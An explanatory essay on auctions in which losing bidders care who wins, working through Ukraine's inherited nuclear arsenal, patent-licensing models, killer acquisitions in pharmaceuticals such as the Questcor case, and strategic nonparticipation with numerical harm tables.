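# Selling an Asset When the Losers Care Who Gets It: Allocative Externalities, Participation Threats and Transfers of AI Technology

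## Sales in which the losers care who wins

An allocative externality is the effect that one party's ownership of an asset has on another party. Textbook auctions usually leave it out. They assume that a bidder who fails to win a painting is no worse off than before, whoever gets it. When the asset is a weapon, a patent, an advanced chip or a licence to run a phone network, the winner's ownership affects the losers, and the effect can depend on who wins. Economists then call the externality identity-dependent. The theory of such sales is part of auction theory, and its best-known example is the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union.

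### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukraine, carrying 1,240 warheads by Sinovets and Budjeryn's count in *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017), as well as bombers, cruise missiles and nearly 2,900 tactical weapons. By June 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) examine why the United States and Russia paid so much over old-fashioned weapons that neither had any use for. They list a first American payment of $175 million under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which financed the dismantling of Soviet weapons; $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling in 1994; another $200 million from President Clinton; and Russia's presumed cancellation of about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. If none of these items overlap, they total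 just under $2 billion, compared with the $3 billion Ukraine demanded. They suggest that the two countries paid because they feared the weapons would otherwise go elsewhere, probably to some Middle Eastern states. When others fear a sale in this way, the seller may even earn the most by not selling to anyone.

Ukraine held nuclear weapons that it could not fire. In *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn explains that only Russia's president had the briefcase and the code that could authorise a launch. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared an oral code with the general in command of the missiles, who was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it, so Kravchuk's veto depended on that general's loyalty. Russia had also apparently disabled the missiles, according to *American-Ukrainian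 Nuclear Relations* (Popadiuk, 1996). But Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, heard from Ukrainian officials and later from retired Russian officers that Ukrainian personnel alone guarded the stored warheads. Budjeryn, who had written otherwise about the central storage sites, accepts the correction. For the economists' purposes, custody matters more than launch codes, since a holder who cannot use a weapon may still be able to pass it on or lose it to thieves.

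It is doubtful that anybody threatened to pass the arsenal on to a third country. The nearest thing to an offer appears in a Russian army newspaper of November 1992, translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), an American digest of the foreign press. Reporters there ask a military spokesman about Kyiv's suggestion that Moscow buy the warheads "like tomatoes or cucumbers". The proposed buyer was Russia itself, and the newspaper was hardly neutral. Popadiuk also records that members of Ukraine's parliament wanted the right to sell the highly enriched uranium from the warheads. There is no clear evidence of an offer to a third country, although many of the files remain classified, and Jehiel and colleagues cite no source for saying that Middle Eastern buyers were interested. American officials did worry about terrorists and accidents, but they worried mostly that Ukraine would keep the arsenal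 and become a new nuclear state.

Ukraine's government took advantage of that worry. Ukraine's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1993) insisted that the country had never renounced ownership of the warhead components, and linked this claim to compensation. Sinovets and Budjeryn also interpret the ownership claim as grounds for seeking money and security guarantees, and find little sign that Ukrainian leaders seriously planned a deterrent. It is less clear whether anyone designed this as a bargaining strategy. Pifer wonders whether the president and the parliament were playing good cop and bad cop, while Popadiuk thinks weak leadership is the more likely explanation.

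The Trilateral Statement of January 1994 set out the terms. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium with reactor fuel, 100 tons of it according to the Kyiv Post. The United States would pay for eliminating missiles, silos and bombers, and Ukraine would receive security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. The four governments signed these assurances as the Budapest Memorandum that December. These terms somewhat weaken the economists' account, because the fuel was an ordinary payment for something of commercial value and the dismantling money covered a cost. Only the economic aid, the debt relief and the assurances could have been payments made out of fear.

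Russia broke the assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022. Ukrainian support for renewing nuclear status reached 49.3% in 2014, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn, up from an earlier high of 33% in 1994. Yuriy Kostenko, a former minister who helped negotiate the disarmament, complains in openDemocracy's *West 'closed door' on Ukraine after nuclear disarmament, says key negotiator* that it left the country without its most powerful means of protection. Pifer and colleagues are divided over the memorandum, which Robin Möser calls "profoundly useless". In a separate commentary, Pifer argues that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost its partnerships with the United States and NATO and Western support for its loans. He adds that it lacked the industry to sustain a deterrent, and Budjeryn agrees. Pifer also grants that the outcome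 might have been different if Kyiv had seriously feared an invasion. Some people saw the weakness of the assurances at the time. A diplomat quoted in *NPT and East Europe*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE, described them as "a special piece of paper" for use at home. On balance, Ukraine seems to have given up weapons it could hardly have maintained and received most of the material compensation it was promised, but the security assurances failed.

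### The model

The economists' version has one seller, one indivisible asset and several possible buyers. Write v_i for the valuation of buyer i: what i gains by getting the asset, compared with nobody getting it and before any payment. Write h_ij for the harm to party j if party i gets the asset, again compared with nobody getting it. The first letter stands for the holder and the second for the sufferer, and h_ij is negative if j benefits. The full list of these numbers is the harm table. All of them start from the status quo, in which the seller keeps the asset, nobody uses it, and every party's payoff is zero. If i buys at a price p, then

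- buyer i ends up with v_i − p,
- the seller ends up with p,
- every other party j ends up with −h_ij.

For a patent that lowers costs, Jehiel and colleagues calculate valuations and harms from profits. A firm's valuation is its profit with the patent minus its profit before the sale. The harm to a rival is the rival's profit before the sale minus its profit afterwards.

In an ordinary auction, a party can guarantee itself zero by not taking part. Here it cannot, because j suffers h_ij if i gets the asset, whether or not j took part. Jehiel and colleagues remark that buyers cannot "escape to the moon", and Kodritsch's (2011) *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities* singles this out as one of the model's important assumptions. The seller still cannot take money from a party that refuses to join, or force the asset on it. But if j refuses and k gets the asset, j is left with −h_kj.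 A party's outside option is what it ends up with if it refuses to take part, and here that depends on what the seller and the other parties then do. A seller makes a participation threat when it announces in advance who will get the asset if j refuses.

This invented example has three buyers, A, B and C. Each row shows what each buyer would gain or lose, before payments, if the party on the left got the asset.

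| Who gets the asset | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −7 | −4 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 8 | −3 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The valuations of A, B and C are 10, 8 and 5. The harms are the other entries with the sign reversed, so h_AB is 7, and h_CB is −1 because B is slightly better off when C has the asset. The joint value of a sale is the buyer's valuation minus the harms to the others. For A that is 10 − 7 − 4 = −1, so selling to the party with the highest valuation is worse than not selling. For B it is 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, and for C it is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. A sale is efficient for the parties counted only if its joint value is positive and the largest available, so the efficient buyer is C, who has the lowest valuation. Prices don't affect the joint value, because the seller receives whatever the buyers pay. The joint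 value also leaves out effects on people outside the table, which is a more serious concern. If a sale to C also harmed a fourth country by 6, it would be efficient for these parties but harmful overall once that country was counted.

The most B should bid depends on who would otherwise get the asset. If it would go to A, winning takes B from −7 to 8, so B should be willing to pay up to 15. If it would go to C, winning takes B only from 1 to 8, and the limit is 7. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) write in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* that for such a bidder "the mere notion of value is not well defined", because it depends on a guess about who else would win. A bid of 15 from B would be a preemptive bid, one that a party makes partly to keep the asset from a rival. A firm that patents an invention to shut out a competitor has the same motive. A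 party may also do better by staying out of a sale to change who wins it. This is strategic nonparticipation, and it differs from lack of interest because the result still affects the party that stays out.

### Rules, predictions and commitment

An auction is a sale in which bids determine, under rules fixed beforehand, who gets the asset and who pays what. It is one kind of mechanism, which is any set of announced rules that turns what the parties say or bid into an allocation and payments. In the setting of Jehiel and colleagues, the seller first announces a mechanism, the buyers then decide simultaneously whether to take part, and those who accept play by its rules. To predict the result, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own. There can be several equilibria, and with harms like those above,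 they can have quite different winners.

The seller also needs commitment, the ability to carry out an announced plan even when another choice would earn more. Suppose the seller tells A that B will get the asset if A stays out, because A most fears B's owning it. If A stays out, C will pay up to 8 to avoid losing to B (its valuation of 5 plus a harm of 3), while B will pay only up to 7 to avoid losing to C. A seller without commitment would therefore sell to C, and A, foreseeing this, has less to fear from staying out. Jehiel and colleagues assume full commitment, as most work on mechanism design does.

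Ukraine fits these definitions awkwardly. The model sets everyone's payoff at zero when the seller keeps the asset, but Ukraine keeping the weapons was the outcome Washington and Moscow most wanted to prevent. A working arsenal would also have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year, according to an estimate quoted by Jehiel and colleagues. Russia received the warheads on the understanding that it would destroy them, whereas the model treats harms as fixed and does not allow contracts about what the buyer does with the asset. The two main payers also did not act separately. Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, describes the United States and Russia as acting together against any new nuclear state. Finally, the commitment that failed was on the paying side. Ukraine gave up the warheads permanently and took some of its payment in promises, a risk that does not arise in the model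 because buyers pay in money. The example does support the more basic claim that parties who don't want to own an asset will pay to influence where it ends up.

### Related externalities and the origin in patent licensing

Jehiel and Moldovanu use the European auctions of third-generation mobile phone licences as an illustration. A phone company's future profit depended on which competitors won licences, because a small local firm would affect it differently from a large one with networks across the continent. This is an identity-dependent allocative externality. The company's profit also depended on facts about costs and demand that competitors knew privately. This is an informational externality, which arises when one party privately knows something that determines another party's payoff. The two can also occur together in the sale of a weapon, when only the buyer knows how likely it is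 to use it. A seller then has to design the rules so that the parties have reason to reveal what they know.

An allocative externality can also be anonymous, meaning its size depends only on how many buyers get the asset. With a single asset and identical firms, every entry in the harm table is the same number. Each bidder can then work out what winning is worth without guessing which rival would win otherwise.

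Economists first studied the idea in this anonymous form, in work on patents. In 1986 Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, and separately Morton Kamien and Yair Tauman, studied an inventor who sells licences to competing firms. Both papers, as Jehiel and colleagues summarise them, treat the firms as identical, compare auctions with fixed fees and royalties, and find that auctions earn the inventor more. An auction earns more than a fixed fee because it worsens a firm's outside option, the profit it makes if it declines a licence. Let W(k) be the profit of a firm with a licence when k firms have one, and L(k) the profit of a firm without. Under a fixed fee, a firm that declines leaves k − 1 licensed rivals, so it will pay at most W(k) − L(k − 1). In an auction of exactly k licences, another firm takes the licence it declined, so it will pay up to W(k) − L(k). This is the larger amount, because a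 firm without a licence earns less when more of its rivals have one. In 1992 Kamien, Shmuel Oren and Tauman described a scheme by which the inventor also collects money from firms that get no licence.

When firms are identical, though, an inventor has no reason to care which rival replaces a firm that refuses. In the mid-1990s Peter Funk, and separately Jehiel and Moldovanu, analysed auctions in which a loser's payoff depends on who wins. In the nuclear weapons paper, Jehiel and colleagues then studied how a seller should exploit such differences. When buyers differ, the seller can threaten that if a party refuses, the asset will go to the rival that party least wants to have it. But their model allows for only one unit and one buyer, whereas the licensing papers let the inventor choose how many licences to sell. That is a reasonable simplification for a single missile, but a much stronger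 one for a patent or software, which a seller can supply to several buyers at once.

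## Measuring how much each possible buyer would harm the others

The figures for buyers A, B and C came from nowhere. In a real sale somebody has to estimate them, and nobody will ever observe most of them, because only one of the possible sales takes place. The estimate goes in this order:

1. Fix the status quo and work out what each party earns in it.
2. List the possible holders, including anyone to whom a buyer is likely to pass the asset on.
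3. For each holder, predict how the parties would then compete and what each would earn.
4. Subtract the status quo earnings. The holder's change is its valuation v_i, and each other party's change, with the sign reversed, is the harm h_ij.
5. Decide whose losses count.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, say the harms may be "a reduced form for the consequences of some future interaction", so an estimate of harm is only as good as the forecast of that interaction. The second step can also go wrong. *Strategic Nonparticipation* cites South Korea's search in the early 1990s for a firm to supply high-speed trains between Seoul and Pusan. Korea wanted the winner to transfer as much technology as possible to local firms, which would become a fourth, low-cost competitor. The losers therefore had to worry about Korean companies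 that were not bidding, and the European bidders would have given those companies better technology than the Japanese bidder would.

### Three firms and a patent

Jehiel and Moldovanu work through the sale of a patent to one of three competing firms. They write the costs as letters, but the steps are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the price is 100 minus the firms' total output. Firms 1 and 2 can each make a unit for 20, while firm 3, which has older equipment, spends 40. The patented process would lower firm 3's cost but is of no use to the other two.

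The firms compete as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's model. Each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price falls until buyers take everything. Write P for the price, Q for total output, and c_i and q_i for firm i's unit cost and output. One more unit earns firm i the margin P − c_i but lowers the price by 1 on the q_i units it already sells, so the firm stops expanding when q_i = P − c_i. Its profit, margin times output, is therefore q_i squared.

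Adding up this condition for the three firms gives Q = 3P − (c_1 + c_2 + c_3). Since Q is also 100 − P, the price must be (100 + c_1 + c_2 + c_3)/4. Putting that back into the condition for q_i gives the profit formula in the paper:

profit of firm i = (100 + c_j + c_k − 3c_i)² / 16

where j and k are the other two firms. Before the sale, firms 1 and 2 each earn (100 + 20 + 40 − 60)²/16 = 625, and firm 3 earns (100 + 20 + 20 − 120)²/16 = 25.

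If the patent lowers firm 3's cost to 35, firm 3 earns 35²/16, or about 76.6, so v_3 is about 51.6. Each rival's profit falls to 95²/16, or about 564.1, a loss of about 60.9. If the patent lowers the cost to 25, firm 3 earns 65²/16 and each rival earns 85²/16. If firm 1 or firm 2 gets the patent instead, no firm's costs change, so every entry in that firm's row of the harm table is zero.

| | Before the sale | Firm 3's cost falls to 35 | Firm 3's cost falls to 25 |
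|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 45 | 43.75 | 41.25 |
| Total output | 55 | 56.25 | 58.75 |
| Profit of firm 1 (and of firm 2) | 625 | 564.1 | 451.6 |
| Profit of firm 3 | 25 | 76.6 | 264.1 |
| Firm 3's valuation, v_3 | | 51.6 | 239.1 |
| Harm to each rival, h_31 and h_32 | | 60.9 | 173.4 |
| Joint value for the three firms | | −70.3 | −107.8 |
| Gain to consumers | | 69.5 | 213.3 |
| Joint value with consumers counted | | −0.8 | 105.5 |

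With the smaller improvement, each rival alone loses more than firm 3 gains, while with the larger one, firm 3 gains more than either rival loses but less than the two lose together. Firm 3's gain and each rival's loss are equal, at 96, when firm 3's cost falls to 32. If its cost stays above 32, either rival would pay more to keep the patent from firm 3 than firm 3 would pay to have it. A sale to firm 3 benefits the three firms as a group only if its cost falls below about 14.5, well under its rivals' costs.

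### Adding the consumers

The figures so far leave out the people who buy the product. Their consumer surplus is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand, it equals the area of a triangle, Q²/2. In the status quo it is 55²/2 = 1,512.5. When firm 3's cost falls to 25, it rises to 58.75²/2, or about 1,725.8, a gain of about 213. Adding this gain to the firms' joint value of minus 108 gives a net gain to society of about 105.

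The smaller improvement leaves society worse off by only 0.8, because consumers gain about 69.5 and the firms together lose slightly more. Firm 3 saves 5 on each of the 5 units it made before, which is worth 25. But it also takes 2.5 units of business from its rivals, and making those units for 35 each instead of the rivals' 20 wastes 37.5. The extra output is worth about 11.7 more to consumers than it costs to make, which is slightly less than the net loss from the other two effects. Using the patent does more good than harm only if it brings firm 3's cost below about 34.8.

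Whether the sale looks good or bad therefore depends on whose gains and losses are counted, and the right list depends on what the table is for. Predicting bids requires only the losses of parties able to bid or otherwise act, as those parties see them. Consumers rarely bid, so their 213 has no effect on the price of the patent. Someone deciding whether to allow the sale should count everyone affected. A government selling an asset may also take everyone into account. Jehiel and Moldovanu note in their later survey that the governments selling mobile phone licences cared about consumers, and hence about how many licences went to new entrants. Adding up everyone's gains and losses still involves a judgement, because it treats a gain of 1 to a consumer as cancelling a loss of 1 to a shareholder. A regulator who cared only about consumers would approve both versions of the sale.

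### Buying a patent to keep it out of use

Firms 1 and 2 might pay for a patent they cannot use. A better-known version of this argument concerns a single firm protecting a monopoly. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, restates his 1982 argument with David Newbery. An outsider who wins a patent on a competing technology can earn at most one firm's profit in a two-firm market. The monopolist would lose the difference between its monopoly profit and its own profit in that market. The monopolist's loss is larger than the outsider's gain whenever two competitors together earn less than one monopolist would, as they usually do.

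With the same demand as before, suppose a monopolist has a unit cost of 20 and a patent would let an outsider produce at 30. Alone, the monopolist sells 40 units at a price of 60 and earns 1,600. If the outsider enters, the price falls to 50, the monopolist earns 900 and the outsider earns 400. The outsider should therefore pay up to 400 for the patent. The monopolist should pay up to 700 to prevent entry, although it would not use the patent because its own process is better. Consumers would then miss a gain of 450, and the total of profits and consumer surplus would be 150 lower than with entry.

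The argument weakens as the technology gets better. Economists call an innovation drastic if its owner could charge the full monopoly price and still undercut the old technology's cost. Competition from the old monopolist then doesn't limit what the outsider can earn, so both have the same reason to bid. Moderate improvements are most at risk of being shelved, as in the three-firm example. Jehiel and Moldovanu think this explains "sleeping" patents, which their owners leave unused, and add that consumers lose as a result. They do, but society as a whole doesn't necessarily lose. In the example, it would be slightly better off if a rival shelved a patent that lowered firm 3's cost only to 35.

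Salant (1982) quickly objected, in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, that if owners can transfer patents, preemptive patenting never occurs and the more efficient inventor wins the race. The numbers above show why. Suppose the outsider gets the patent and the monopolist then buys it. The two firms earn 1,600 under one owner and only 1,300 apart, so the sale creates 300 to share. If they split it equally, the monopolist pays 550. The outsider's gain from winning and the monopolist's loss are then both 550, so neither has a reason to outbid the other. The gain and loss are equal however they split the 300, because the outsider receives whatever the monopolist pays. The market still ends up as a monopoly. Competition law might forbid the resale, however, and then the original argument stands.

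Gilbert's further conditions are that the patent must be the only way into the market, that it must give solid protection, and that the incumbent must not already face competition. John Vickers showed in 1985 that when a market has many similar firms and the improvement on offer is small, an outsider has more to gain than any of them. It would go from nothing to a whole firm's profit, while an existing firm would add only a little to what it has. Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research is uncertain, so a monopolist may invest less than a challenger because a success partly replaces profits it already earns. Her objection applies to races to invent something. It has much less force in the sale of an existing asset, where the highest bidder gets it for certain.

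Unused patents are common. Mundell (2006), a journalist summarising a European Commission report, writes that about a third of European patents have no industrial or commercial use, and that roughly half of these were taken out to block rivals. Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, surveyed inventors in Europe, the United States and Japan and also found that owners neither used nor traded a substantial share. But taking out a patent to block a rival is different from outbidding the rival for one, and some patents go unused for reasons unrelated to rivals. *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing* models a firm facing uncertain technology and demand, and finds that it may sensibly invent something and wait, with no wish to exclude anybody. Forcing such firms to develop their patents would probably discourage research.

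### Evidence from drug companies

The best evidence of blocking purchases comes from the pharmaceutical industry, where researchers can use public records to follow a project after its owner changes. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug in the same therapeutic class with the same mechanism of action. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than acquired projects without overlap. The two groups did not detectably differ before the purchase.

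The drop was concentrated where the buyer had most to lose, in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent had a long time to run. Overlapping deals also bunched just under the value at which American law requires firms to notify the authorities. Cunningham and colleagues considered more innocent explanations. Buyers might drop the weakest of several projects, but the result also held for companies with only one drug. Buyers might want the staff, but only 22% of the inventors went on to work for them. The researchers estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to kill the project. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the motive exists, but because it is inferred from averages, it cannot identify which deals had that motive.

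Individual killer acquisitions are very hard to identify. In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) examined pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements. They found enough information on 3,193 deals, of which 240 brought together closely overlapping projects. In 183 of these, at least one overlapping drug was later discontinued. After removing cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason, and three in which the drug turned out to be still in development, they had 89 deals that deserved further scrutiny, or 37% of the overlapping deals. It is unclear how many of these were killer acquisitions, because public sources seldom showed whether the drugs were close substitutes or whether the project would have stopped anyway. A statistical model designed to flag suspicious deals in advance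 didn't help much either. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that investigators need the companies' internal documents.

Investigators built a detailed account of one case, involving the American company Questcor. Questcor owned Acthar, the only drug of its type sold in the United States and a standard treatment for a rare seizure disorder in infants. It raised the price from $40 a vial to over $34,000, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), which the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, filed with five states. Novartis, a Swiss company, sold a synthetic equivalent called Synacthen abroad and decided in 2011 to sell the American rights. Three firms made formal offers and planned to undercut Acthar.

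The complaint alleges that only months before Questcor bid for Synacthen, senior people there had doubted whether it would have any positive value for the company. When Questcor learned in October 2012 that someone else was trying to buy Synacthen, it quickly made an offer, and it won with a guaranteed minimum of $135 million. BioWorld reports that another company, Retrophin, said in its own lawsuit that it had offered $16 million. The gap gives some idea of what Questcor would pay to avoid a competitor, but it isn't a precise measure of the harm, because the FTC describes the three rival offers as including milestone payments and royalties. Those bidders might eventually have paid more than the sums they guaranteed.

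Questcor's parent company, Mallinckrodt, settled with the FTC in 2017, agreeing to pay $100 million and to license Synacthen for two of Acthar's uses. Mallinckrodt continued to "strongly disagree" with the allegations, as quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*, and no court ruled on them. It also kept the rights to Synacthen for other conditions and was working on one of them, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, according to Fierce Pharma's *Mallinckrodt's Acthar drama continues with $100M FTC settlement*. So Mallinckrodt had not simply shelved the drug, although developing it for a disease that Acthar didn't treat would have posed little threat to Acthar.

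### How the estimates go wrong

The Questcor case also shows that the measured harm depends on the starting point. American patients could not buy Synacthen before or after the sale, so Questcor's purchase harmed none of them relative to a status quo in which Novartis keeps the rights. The loss appears only when one compares Questcor's row of the harm table with the rows for the three other bidders.

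Today's profits can also be the wrong baseline, because they may change even without the sale. Suppose that in the three-firm example firm 3 could reduce its cost to 35 on its own. The patent, which reduces its cost to 25, is then worth 187.5 to firm 3 instead of 239.1, and the harm to each rival is 112.5 instead of 173.4. The higher harm figure, which uses today's profits as the baseline, includes losses the rivals would suffer anyway.

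The forecast of later behaviour is even less certain. If the three firms sold identical goods and competed by cutting prices instead of choosing quantities, firms 1 and 2 would drive the price down to their cost of 20. Firm 3 would sell nothing at a cost of 40, 35 or 25, and every entry in the harm table would be zero. Real markets are seldom so extreme, but it is unsettling that the results depend so heavily on one assumption about how firms compete. Synacthen adds another uncertainty. Doctors abroad had used it for decades, but American regulators had not approved it and might never have done so. The harm is then an expected loss, the chance of approval multiplied by the loss if approval comes, and people with the same evidence can disagree widely about that chance.

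Parties that do not exist yet are the easiest to forget. Cunningham and colleagues say that killing a project hurts consumers, but they call the overall effect on society ambiguous. Some people may start drug companies because an established firm might buy them out, so blocking such purchases could reduce the number of new projects. It could also improve the projects that are started, if the hope of a buyout leads inventors to work on whatever most threatens an established firm.

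## Predicting what an ordinary auction will do

Once someone has estimated the harms, the next step is to predict the result of an ordinary auction. In a sealed-bid auction, each party submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In an open ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. When losers don't care who wins, the party with the highest valuation wins and pays roughly the second-highest valuation, so anyone who knows the valuations can predict the result. Under the same condition, a bidder in a second-price auction can do no better than bid its own valuation, whatever the others do.

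### A different limit for each rival

That advice fails when losers suffer harm because, as with buyer B earlier, the most a party should pay depends on who would win otherwise. If that is k, party i should be willing to pay up to v_i + h_ki. Call this i's limit against k. Buyers A, B and C, whose valuations were 10, 8 and 5, have these limits:

| Bidder | If A would win otherwise | If B would win otherwise | If C would win otherwise | If nobody would |
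|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 15 | | 7 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 8 | | 5 |

Party i can win at a price p in equilibrium if no other party's limit against i is above p and i's own limit against the runner-up is at least p. Here only B can win. A would have to pay 15 to outbid B, but its highest limit is 13. C, the efficient buyer, would have to pay 12 to outbid A, but its highest limit is 9. B can outbid A by paying about 13. It does so even though the asset is worth only 8 to it, because its payoff is then −5, compared with −7 if A wins.

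With only two bidders, the auction sells to the better buyer, meaning the one whose purchase gives the two bidders the higher joint value. B beats A if v_B + h_AB > v_A + h_BA, which is equivalent to v_B − h_BA > v_A − h_AB, a comparison of the joint values of the two sales. A's bid reflects the harm that B would do to A. But a third party that is not the runner-up has no influence on the price, so the harm it would suffer doesn't affect the outcome. Even with two bidders, the sale may be a mistake. If each values the asset at 1 and would lose 5 if the other won, both bid about 6 and both end at −5, and only the seller gains.

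*Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) proves that a first-price auction of this kind always has at least one equilibrium. The proof also gives a way to find one. Any party that wants the asset can be the first holder, at a price of zero, and anyone who would rather win at the current price then takes it. Whenever the same situation recurs, the price rises by a small step. The process ends when nobody wants to take the asset from its holder. In the example, C drops out by the time the price reaches 9, and A and B continue until A gives up at 13.

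Companies sometimes appear to bid this way. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000), in *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers*, quote a report in The Economist about Singapore Airlines' large order for aircraft engines. Pratt & Whitney and General Electric had been prepared to lose money on the order, so when Rolls-Royce won it, they assumed that Rolls-Royce had accepted an even bigger loss. The order was prestigious, and the losers could expect to be at a disadvantage when bidding for other airlines' business. But a rival's guess about the winner's losses is weak evidence, and an engine maker might also accept a loss on one order because an airline that has bought its engines is likely to buy more.

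### Two outcomes from the same harm table

With three or more bidders, even a complete harm table may not determine the winner. In an example adapted from Jehiel and Moldovanu, with numbers in place of their variables, three firms each value the asset at 10. Firms 1 and 2 are close rivals, and each would lose 6 if the other won. Firm 3 would lose 4 if either of them won. If firm 3 won, firms 1 and 2 would each lose 2.

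If firms 1 and 2 each expect the other to win, each is willing to pay 16, and firm 3 drops out at 14. One of the two close rivals wins at about 16, and both end at −6. If firms 1 and 2 both expect firm 3 to win, each is willing to pay only 12. Firm 3 would pay up to 14 to beat either of them, so it wins at just over 12, and all three firms end at about −2. In both cases, the result confirms what the firms expected.

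All three bidders prefer the second outcome, which is also the efficient one. Selling to firm 3 has a joint value of 6, while selling to firm 1 or 2 has a joint value of zero. The seller, however, earns about 4 less under it. Which outcome occurs depends on whom the bidders expect to win, and a forecaster can learn about that only from the bidders' history or their behavior before the sale. Better estimates of harm would not help, because the example already assumes that everybody knows every number.

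### When two rivals want to block the same sale

The example of the three firms and the patent raises a different problem. If the patent would cut firm 3's cost to 35, firm 3 would gain 51.6 by winning it, and firms 1 and 2 would each lose 60.9. Neither of those two would lose anything if the other won. So if all three bid, firm 1 or firm 2 wins for a little over 51.6 and leaves the patent unused, and the other gets the same protection without paying.

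Firms 1 and 2 would each like the other to pay. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that, if the firms first decide whether to take part, there is no equilibrium in which all three are certain to take part. If firm 1 were going to win, it would do better to stay away, because firm 2 would then outbid firm 3 by itself.

But if firms 1 and 2 both stay away, firm 3 gets the patent for almost nothing. Suppose they decide independently whether to take part, and each is equally likely to end up paying if both do. Let q be the probability that the other one takes part. A firm that takes part pays 51.6 if the other stays away, and half of that on average if the other also takes part. A firm that stays away loses 60.9 if the other does too, and otherwise nothing. The two choices are equally costly when

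51.6(1 − q) + 25.8q = 60.9(1 − q)

which gives a q of about 0.27. Both firms then stay away about 54% of the time. Firm 3 gets the patent in more than half of all cases, although either rival would have gained by outbidding it. In their later survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu compare such a contest to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to bear the cost. The two rivals could agree to share it, if the law allowed them to.

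If the patent would reduce firm 3's cost to 25, firm 3 wins even when every firm bids. It gains 239.1, while neither rival will pay more than 173.4, so the price is about 173.4. Neither rival includes the other's loss in its bid. Their combined loss is 346.8, which is more than firm 3's gain, so firms 1 and 2 would win if they could bid jointly.

However, firm 3's victory is a good result once consumers are counted. By the earlier thresholds, successful blocking harms society as a whole only if the patent would reduce firm 3's cost to between 32 and about 34.8. Below that range, firm 3 outbids its rivals, and above it, the patent does more harm than good. The range is narrow by luck, since the bidders ignore consumers.

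### Staying out on purpose

An ordinary auction with no entry fee costs nothing to attend, since a bidder can always bid zero. But when losers suffer harm, a party's presence can frighten the others into bidding more. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that a party can therefore be better off staying away, whether it would have won or lost.

Take three firms that each value the asset at 5, with these harms:

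| Who gets the asset | Harm to firm 1 | Harm to firm 2 | Harm to firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | | 2 | 9 |
| Firm 2 | 6 | | 3 |
| Firm 3 | 10 | 4 | |

If all three firms bid, firm 1 wins at about 14 and ends with a payoff of −9. It would pay up to 11 to keep the asset from firm 2, which will pay at most 9, and up to 15 to keep it from firm 3, which will pay at most 14. If firm 1 stays out, firm 2 wins at about 8, because it will pay up to 9 to beat firm 3, and firm 3 will pay no more than 8 to beat firm 2. Firm 1 then suffers a harm of 6, which is better than losing 9 by paying 14 for an asset worth 5.

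Taking part and bidding zero would not work as well for firm 1 as staying out. If firm 2 were about to win at 9, firm 1 would be tempted to outbid it and end with a payoff of about −4. Firm 3 would then fear again that firm 1 might win, and the price would climb back to 14. Firm 1 benefits from staying out only if the others know that it cannot enter later.

A losing bidder can gain by staying out of the auction, as buyer A can in the first example. When A, B and C all bid, B wins at about 13 and A loses 3. B pays that much only to keep A from winning. If A stays out, C's limit of 8 beats B's limit of 7, so C wins and A loses 2 instead of 3. So A does better by not bidding, despite having the highest valuation, and the asset goes to C, the efficient buyer. But A gains only if C bids, and C may not bother if it expects A to bid, because it would then have no chance of winning. In their version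 of this case, Jehiel and Moldovanu find the same two equilibria, one in which A stays out and one in which C does.

They think that the French food company BSN was in A's position during the 1992 battle for the mineral water company Perrier. After fighting Italy's Agnelli group, the owner of Fiat, for months over control of Perrier, BSN proposed that Nestlé, a powerful competitor, take it over. The Economist explained that BSN's head, Antoine Riboud, feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé. BSN made its withdrawal credible by selling its minority stake in Perrier to Nestlé. The case fits the theory only loosely, because BSN did more than stay away. It chose the buyer it preferred, strengthened that buyer's position and received money for its shares.

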